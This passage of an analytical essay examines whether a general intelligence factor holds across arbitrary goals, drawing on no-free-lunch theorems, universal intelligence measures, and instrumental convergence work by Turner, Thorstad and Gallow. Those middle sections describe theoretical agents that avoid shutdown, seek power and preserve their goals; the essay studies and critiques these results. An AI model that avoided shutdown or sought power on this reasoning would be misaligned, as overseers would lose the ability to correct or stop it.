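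Wolpert agrees that real problems are not uniformly distributed, and describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving results rather than a claim about the world. But he argues that showing that the real distribution is uneven doesn't tell us which algorithm to use. An algorithm that assumes smooth objectives will do badly if the real ones are jagged, so someone has to specify the pattern and match the algorithm to it. Wolpert and Macready use the term "alignment" for how well an algorithm suits the distribution of problems it is used on, and an algorithm does well when the two are aligned.

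For the general factor, the objection is therefore a reason to choose a different task distribution, and that choice still needs defending. Excluding patternless tasks may well be right, but anyone who does so has to say which patterns count.

A thought experiment by Wolpert shows what happens if we refuse to make such a choice. Two professors, Smith and Jones, each design a search algorithm for every objective they receive, and Smith's algorithms have done better most of the time. If all possibilities are equally likely, we have no more reason to expect Smith's algorithms to keep doing better than to expect Jones's to start doing better.

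The inference from a test battery to untried tasks has the same form, so equal weighting would rule it out too. Equal weighting is a poor argument against the general factor in particular, because it would also rule out every other inference from past to future, such as expecting a bridge that has held for years to hold tomorrow. Someone who trusts experience elsewhere needs a more specific reason to doubt that a good test score predicts success at a new goal, such as evidence that test builders chose unusually similar tasks.

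### Giving simple environments more weight

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), proposed weighting environments by their simplicity. An environment here includes the rewards, so it also sets the goal. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that some unevenness is unavoidable, because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. The measure is:

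universal intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × expected reward

K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The program has to run on some particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.

Simplicity weighting gives some agents a higher average score than others. In a small example of our own, an agent sees the answer to one yes/no question and predicts the answer to a second. Pairs of answers that match are simpler, so we give them more weight. The table shows whether each rule predicts the second answer correctly (1) or not (0).

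| Rule | Yes, yes (weight 0.4) | No, no (weight 0.4) | Yes, no (weight 0.1) | No, yes (weight 0.1) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Give the opposite answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Always say yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always say no | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, every rule would average 0.5. With these weights, the rule that expects the pattern to continue is clearly the best.

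However, a higher average score does not imply a positive manifold, because changing the weights changes the averages but not the correlations. Across these four rules, the two likely truths have a correlation of 0, and the average of all six correlations is still −1/3.

A different population gives a different result with the same weights. Suppose agents differ only in how often they repeat the first answer. An agent that repeats it 90% of the time has an expected score of 0.9 on both likely truths and 0.1 on both unlikely ones. For an agent that repeats it 60% of the time, the expected scores are 0.6 and 0.4. Expected scores on the likely truths now correlate at 1 with each other and at −1 with those on the unlikely ones. A battery drawn only from the likely truths would show a perfect positive manifold.

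We can say more exactly when differences in the average do imply positive correlations. If every task has a variance of 1 and task i has weight wᵢ, then:

variance of the weighted averages = Σ wᵢ² + Σ wᵢwⱼrᵢⱼ

The last sum runs over all pairs of different tasks and counts each pair in both orders. In the table, the variance of the weighted averages is 0.18 in these units, and Σ wᵢ² is 0.34. The correlations therefore contribute −0.16, so they are negative on average even though one rule is far better overall. If the weight is spread over thousands of tasks, Σ wᵢ² is close to zero, and clear differences between agents' averages require correlations that are positive on average. Simplicity weighting can put much of the weight on a few short programs, so we can't assume that Σ wᵢ² is close to zero.

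Correlations that are positive on average can still include many negative ones. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a related example using AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which no computer can fully implement. AIXI uses the simplicity weights as its initial beliefs about which environment it is in, and it has the highest possible universal intelligence. It would still be a terrible driver at first, because it starts out knowing nothing about cars or roads. Google's driving software would do better on the road but worse in environments unrelated to driving.

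Researchers could measure the correlations directly, along with average scores, by giving many different agents the same sample of environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes how to sample environments by generating random bits until they form a complete program. Simpler environments come up more often, because random bits are more likely to form a short program than a long one.

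### The choice of reference machine

Anyone who samples environments this way must first choose the machine that runs the programs. According to *Universal Intelligence*, Kolmogorov complexity is an excellent universal measure because it is largely independent of this choice. Switching to another machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines.

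That is more reassuring for measuring an environment's complexity than for weighting it. If the translation program takes 100 bits, it hardly changes the complexity of an environment that needs a million bits, but it could still change the environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how badly a weighting can go wrong. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action determines whether it earns the maximum reward forever or nothing. They choose the weights so that this environment has 99.9% of the total. An agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001, however well it does in other environments.

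They use the same trick against AIXI. By rewarding every first action except the one AIXI takes, they can push its score as close to zero as they like while other agents score almost 1. They also prove that for any computable agent, including one that does nothing, some choice of machine puts its score near the maximum.

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter suggest treating two of their examples as unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural machine. One idea is to allow only machines that a short program can translate to or from a standard one. But someone must still choose the standard machine, as Leike and Hutter and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) both point out. A short translation can also still allow a large distortion. In one of Leike and Hutter's constructions, the distorted machine can run the original machine's programs with only ten extra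 bits, yet this cuts their weight to about a thousandth.

The same freedom applies to our ten-question example. Someone could design a machine with very short programs for the five tasks based on "yes", and someone else could do the same for the five based on "no". Both would be weighting tasks by simplicity, but they would rank the predictors in opposite orders.

People who avoid deliberate tricks would probably agree that many of the same patterns are simple. For example, repeating an answer takes a short program in any ordinary programming language. Simplicity weighting is therefore a reasonable way to exclude patternless tasks, and most of us already reason as if simple patterns were more likely. But it is not a neutral way to choose between patterned tasks.

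Leike and Hutter also prove a result that doesn't depend on the weights. No agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, because for any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's. So if the goals include all such environments, no agent can match or beat its rivals at every goal, though these environments may make up a tiny part of any sensible weighting.

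### Chollet's human scope

François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that an intelligence can be general only within some range of tasks, which he calls its scope. He thinks researchers should openly choose the scope of tasks that matter to humans, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale.

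Chollet compares *g* to physical fitness. He expects people's results on athletic tests such as running, swimming and throwing to correlate. We could extract a general factor of fitness from those results, but it would not show that fit people can handle any physical task. Human bodies can climb Everest and play basketball, but they can't survive on Venus or in the atmosphere of Jupiter. Chollet thinks the human mind, similarly, can do far more than it evolved to do, but only a small part of what is conceivable.

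Nobody would survive on Venus without protection, so a test there would fail Jensen's requirement that scores vary. Mental tasks that nobody can do are missing from the positive manifold for the same reason. So we can't infer from a strong general factor what share of possible goals humans are unable to achieve.

Chollet gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, in which the aim is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. People do this very well when there are few cities on a flat map. When asked to find the longest route instead, they do worse than a program that always goes to the farthest unvisited city. Their skill doesn't carry over well, even though the map is the same and they know the new goal. Chollet attributes their success with short routes to perceptual abilities that evolved for navigation.

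This is an example of a skill that serves one goal much better than its opposite. But as with altered arithmetic in language models, a lower average doesn't imply a lower correlation, so researchers would need to test a large group on both tasks to measure the correlation.

Chollet's approach has the advantage of making the choice of tasks explicit. He accepts that preferring one scope to another is "entirely subjective". As with Guttman's definition, a positive manifold within the chosen scope would be a real finding, but it would not be evidence about goals outside that scope.

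### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about the same question in December 2025. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, had said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, he argued that the term refers to human-level intelligence, which only appears general. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

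LeCun and three co-authors answered them in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They summarise Hassabis as arguing that the human brain is general in the sense that a Turing machine is, the standard model of a computer that can run any program. With enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable. They reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is bad at chess compared with ordinary computer programs, they argue.

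Both sides have a point, because they are discussing different sets of tasks. If we count all possible functions equally, LeCun and his co-authors are right that humans can deal with almost none of them. But the same is true of every other agent, since nearly all of those functions have no pattern. Hassabis's argument removes the limits that make some agents better than others. If two brains could both learn anything computable given unlimited time, we still wouldn't know which would learn faster, or whether the faster learner in one subject would also be faster in the next.

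Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue for specialised AI. They restate it in terms of energy, saying that a system that spreads a finite amount over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This is a separate argument, because the original theorem would hold even with unlimited energy. Wolpert and Macready count only how many points an algorithm tries and explicitly leave out computing time.

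The energy argument is plausible, but it doesn't rule out a positive manifold. By our formula for the Kenyan children, two skills that compete for a budget, such as folding proteins and folding laundry, will still correlate positively if systems differ more in the size of their budgets than in how they divide them. The two tasks might also require a system to learn some of the same things. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete for capacity.

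They propose that the field instead aim for an AI that can learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure such an AI by how quickly it learns new skills. This is close to a general ability to learn within a chosen scope, so much of the disagreement with Hassabis is about the word "general". They exclude useless tasks from the scope but do not define usefulness, which they consider largely separate from their argument. The definition matters a great deal for the general factor, because changing it would change the tasks in the battery.

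## Random goals pursued in one shared world

The no-free-lunch theorems cover algorithms that start out knowing nothing about their objective. People usually know what they want, and they pursue their different goals in the same world. What someone learns about money, machines or other people while pursuing one goal can help with the next. This is probably the best reason to expect a positive manifold even over goals picked at random.

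### Ten possible outcomes

An example of our own shows how this could work. Suppose the world has ten possible outcomes, and each goal is to bring about one of them. An agent knows its goal, and with probability c it gains control of the world and picks the outcome it wants. Otherwise it ends up with its default outcome, the one its habits lead to. At every value of c, each outcome is the default for a tenth of the agents. An agent's score on a goal is its chance of success, which is 1 if the goal is its default outcome and c otherwise.

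If half the agents have c = 0.9 and half have c = 0.3, we can calculate the correlation between any two goals:

1. Control has a variance of 0.09. An agent's average score over the ten goals is 0.1 + 0.9c, so differences in control contribute 0.81 × 0.09 = 0.0729 to the variance of each goal and to the covariance between goals.
2. On each goal, one agent in ten gains an extra 1 − c because the goal is its default. This adds 0.09 times the average of (1 − c)², or 0.0225, to the variance.
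3. No agent has two defaults, which lowers the covariance by 0.01 times the same average, or 0.0025.
4. The correlation is therefore 0.0704/0.0954, or 0.74.

The general factor accounts for 76% of the variance in the ten goals, and nobody has selected the goals, because they include every outcome. (If each agent made only one attempt at each goal, luck would lower the correlation to 0.31.)

| Level of control | Average score | Correlation between two goals |
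|---|---|---|
| Half 0.9, half 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| All 0.9 | 0.91 | −1/9 |
| All 0.3 | 0.37 | −1/9 |
| All 0 | 0.10 | −1/9 |

The manifold comes entirely from differences in control. When every agent has c = 0.9, they nearly always get what they want, but they differ only in their defaults, and the correlation is the same as for agents with no control.

The agents also have to know their goals. If they never learned them, those with control could only guess at an outcome, each agent would succeed at one goal in ten, and the average correlation would again be −1/9. If every agent had a 50% chance of discovering its goal and otherwise ended up with its default, the correlation would be 0.20. It would be 0.70 if the agents with more control had a 90% chance of discovering their goals and the others had a 30% chance. So having to discover the goal weakens the manifold much less when discovery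 depends on the same ability as control. Hernández-Orallo's random programs had little ability to discover goals or control outcomes, which may be why reversing their rewards left almost no correlation.

The example also assumes that control works equally well for all ten outcomes, which is close to assuming a general ability. If each agent could reliably bring about only two of the outcomes, and different agents had different pairs, the average correlation would again be −1/9. Whether the positive manifold extends to arbitrary goals therefore depends on whether the same kinds of control help with most of them.

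### Turner's theorems about most goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis proposes that a few things, such as resources and staying alive, help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of this thesis for Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states. The agent always knows which state it is in, and each action moves it to another state, possibly with some randomness. A goal is a reward function, which gives every state a number, and an optimal agent chooses its actions to collect as much reward as possible over time. The researchers kept the world fixed and studied what optimal agents would do under different reward functions.

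The argument relies on symmetry. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one place where it can stay forever, A, and the right door leads to a choice of two such places, B and C. The agent cares only about where it ends up.

1. Take any reward function under which A is better than both B and C, so that the left door is optimal.
2. Swap the rewards of A and B. Now B is the best, so the right door is optimal.
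3. Every reward function that favours the left door has its own partner that favours the right door. At least as many arrangements of the rewards must therefore favour the right door.

Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be arranged in six ways, two of which favour the left door and four the right. Turner and colleagues show that the same reasoning works whenever the options behind one door include a copy of those behind the other. In their results, "most reward functions" means at least half of the arrangements that favour one door or the other.

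Being switched off is like the left door, because an agent in that state can't go anywhere else. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown if it can reach enough other lasting states. In Pac-Man, an agent that dies immediately can reach only the "game over" state, whereas one that stays alive has thousands of possibilities. Staying alive is therefore optimal under most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

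They also define the power of a state:

power = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over goals of (best achievable value from the state − reward for being there now)

γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state where the agent can stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

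Optimal agents don't always seek power. In one example, an agent can take a route to a choice of three final states, which gives a power of 3/4, or a more direct route to two of the three, which gives a power of 2/3. The direct route is optimal with a probability of 2/3, because the longer one is a detour unless the state that only it reaches is the best.

Turner and colleagues warn that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI systems would seek power. Real agents usually can't observe everything and are rarely optimal, and designers try to choose good reward functions instead of picking them at random. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli extend the argument to a range of less capable decision-makers. Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies misleading.

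### From shared means to correlations

None of these theorems is about correlations between agents. If every agent were optimal and started in the same place, they would all get the same score on any given goal, so there would be no variation to correlate.

Some of the same researchers had earlier speculated that states valuable under one reward function tend strongly to be valuable under others. Like ours, that correlation would be between goals, but its population would be positions in the world instead of agents. We could observe it by putting equally able agents in different positions. Those who began with more money or freedom would do better at most goals, and a general factor would measure their circumstances instead of their skill.

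An appendix to the paper gives an example that is closer to differences in ability. Its world has five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. The agent always knows its reward function but has to learn how the world works. It acts at random at first, then learns to reach three of the final states, and eventually all five. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, its average score rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and then to 5/6.

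We can treat these three stages as three agents. Whatever the goal, the third does at least as well as the second, because it can do everything the second can. The second does at least as well as the first, apart from the negligible chance that random actions reach one of the two hidden states. If agents rank in the same order on two goals, allowing for ties, the correlation between those goals can't be negative. So these three agents would show a positive manifold over every possible reward function on the final states. This result requires each agent to know everything the less able agents know. If one knew only how to reach the first final state and another only how to reach the fifth, their ranking would depend on the goal, as it does for two specialists.

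### An argument about counting states

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts the theorems but doubts that we can learn much from them about what AI systems will do. He separates the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help him, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that an agent acts on the values it has, so how it would act if those values were rearranged is little evidence of how it will act.

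These are good objections to a prediction about a particular agent, but they matter less here. A positive manifold requires only that control helps the agents who have it, and when the goals are arbitrary, it makes sense to consider every arrangement of the rewards.

Thorstad's Dreamland example is a bigger problem for us. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, even though its states could all be harmless internal activities, such as counting sheep. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would value these states almost equally, so having many of them would be little better than having one. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but notes that accepting it means giving up the counting argument, which depends on counting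 any two states as different however similar they are.

The number of options therefore depends on how we divide the world into states, much as the simplicity of an environment depends on the reference machine. Someone who describes shutdown in great detail and the rest of the world roughly could reverse the result by counting more outcomes with the agent off than on. Ordinary descriptions don't do this, and an agent that is switched off can do less. But the claim that control helps with most goals still depends on a judgement about which differences between outcomes count.

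### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also picks goals at random but finds much weaker support for the idea that different goals call for the same means. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires assign a number to each way the world could be. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to satisfy her, that high and low numbers are equally likely, and that her desires for different outcomes are independent. He then asks which choices these random desires would make rational.

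If Sia is choosing between only two acts, neither is more likely to be rational than the other, whatever their consequences. With three or more, some acts can have an advantage. Gallow finds three such biases:

- **Less left to chance.** An act with one certain result could turn out to be very good or very bad by Sia's standards. If an act has four equally likely results, their values partly average out, and its expected value varies only half as much. It is therefore less likely to be the best of several acts. In one of his examples, three acts that leave different amounts to chance have probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.
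- **More choices later.** Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when she takes one. With ten prizes that she is equally likely to want most, she waits on the first day with a probability of 90%.
- **Keeping her desires.** If Sia keeps her desires, she can choose either of two prizes, but if she changes them, she will certainly choose the first. That leaves two possible results if she keeps them and one if she doesn't. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires with a probability of two thirds.

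*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the last of these, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

The second bias resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which offers her the same choice again if she survives. More of her possible plans begin with roulette, so she is more likely to play. The biases can also conflict, since a choice that leads to many others may leave more to chance. In a discussion of the paper, Gallow said he had no idea which would be stronger in such a case.

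He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false, because random desires don't generally favour acquiring resources, technology or greater intelligence. A positive manifold could still arise, because the same ability can help agents that use different means. Suppose Sia's random desires are equally likely to favour either of two acts. An agent that works out which act suits its desires will do better than one that tosses a coin, whichever act that turns out to be.

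Having more options also helps under Gallow's assumptions. Suppose that every agent chooses perfectly, but half of them have one outcome available and half have nine. Each goal gives every outcome an independent random value between 0 and 1, and no two agents share an outcome:

1. The best of m random values averages m/(m + 1). Agents with one outcome therefore average 0.5, and agents with nine average 0.9. The variance of these averages is 0.04.
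2. The best value also varies by luck, with a variance of m/((m + 1)²(m + 2)). This is 0.083 for one outcome and 0.008 for nine, or 0.046 on average.
3. Two goals correlate at about 0.04/(0.04 + 0.046), or 0.47.

If all the agents had nine outcomes, the expected correlation would be zero. So random desires are compatible with a fairly strong positive manifold, as long as agents differ in how many outcomes they can choose from.

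Assuming that desires for different outcomes are independent probably exaggerates this effect. Someone who wants a red car will probably be fairly happy with a maroon one, so nine similar outcomes are worth much less than nine independent ones. Gallow accepts that his probability distribution over desires is the natural thing to object to, but he asks critics which distribution they would use instead.

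### End states and whole histories

Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, so the route an agent takes to a state matters only through the rewards it collects on the way. Gallow lets Sia care about which act she chose, even when the results are otherwise the same. Extending this idea allows goals that rank entire histories, including everything the agent did.

In a small example of our own, an agent presses a button three times, choosing left or right each time. If it presses left first, it picks up a key, and the other two presses determine which of four rooms it ends up in. If it presses right first, the door stays locked and the other presses do nothing. Four of the five possible end states require the key, so if a goal ranks the five at random, picking up the key is the best first move with a probability of 80%.

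There are also eight possible series of presses, and half begin with each button. If a goal ranks these series at random, the probability drops to 50%, and the key is no longer a shared means. Knowledge of the world also stops helping, because an agent that has no idea what the buttons do can carry out "right, left, right" as well as one that has studied the building.

If a history includes what the agent sees as well as what it does, knowledge matters again, but most conceivable sequences of observations are impossible to produce. When the histories are long, most of these goals also have no pattern, like most objectives in the no-free-lunch theorems, so nobody could explain them to an agent. The ten-outcome example depends on the advantage of knowing the goal, which would therefore disappear for nearly all such goals.

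AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises a related point by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that, whatever an agent does, it could have a goal that ranks the resulting history above all others. For example, a robot that only twitches succeeds perfectly if its goal is to twitch in exactly that way.

Shah was responding to coherence arguments, which hold that agents with inconsistent preferences can lose out by their own standards. Someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a pear, another to swap the pear for a plum, and a third to swap the plum for the original apple ends up where they started, but three pennies poorer. Agents that avoid such inconsistencies behave as if maximising the expected value of some goal. Some people inferred that advanced AI systems will be goal-directed, meaning that they consistently make certain outcomes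 more likely. Shah replied that this doesn't follow, because the goal could be a ranking of histories, and any behaviour fits some such ranking, even paying for that circle of swaps.

His point doesn't rule out a positive manifold by itself. In the ten-outcome example, every agent is already perfect at one goal, its default, yet the goals correlate at 0.74 because control helps with the other nine. The manifold disappears only if goals that reward an agent's existing habits, or that make control useless, are common and not just possible. They are common if we include all goals over histories and weight them equally.

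*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence puts pressure on agents to become goal-directed, even if logic doesn't require it. A more practical reply is that developers usually train AI systems by grading results. A system that wasted effort going round in circles would get poor grades, so training would tend to remove that behaviour even if some ranking of histories made it optimal.

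This last reply is convincing for systems that people train in this way, and Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed AI. But the reply relies on an extra fact about how developers choose and reward tasks. It gives us a reason to expect goals about outcomes among the agents we are likely to meet, but doesn't show that control helps with every possible goal.

Restricting goals to end states would also leave out much of what people want. A climber who wants to reach a summit on foot would not accept a helicopter ride, and someone who wants to win fairly cares about how the game went. These are goals over histories, but they are simple to explain and rule out only some ways of reaching the end. Fitness, planning and money still help the climber. A positive manifold will extend to such goals if they leave most kinds of control useful.
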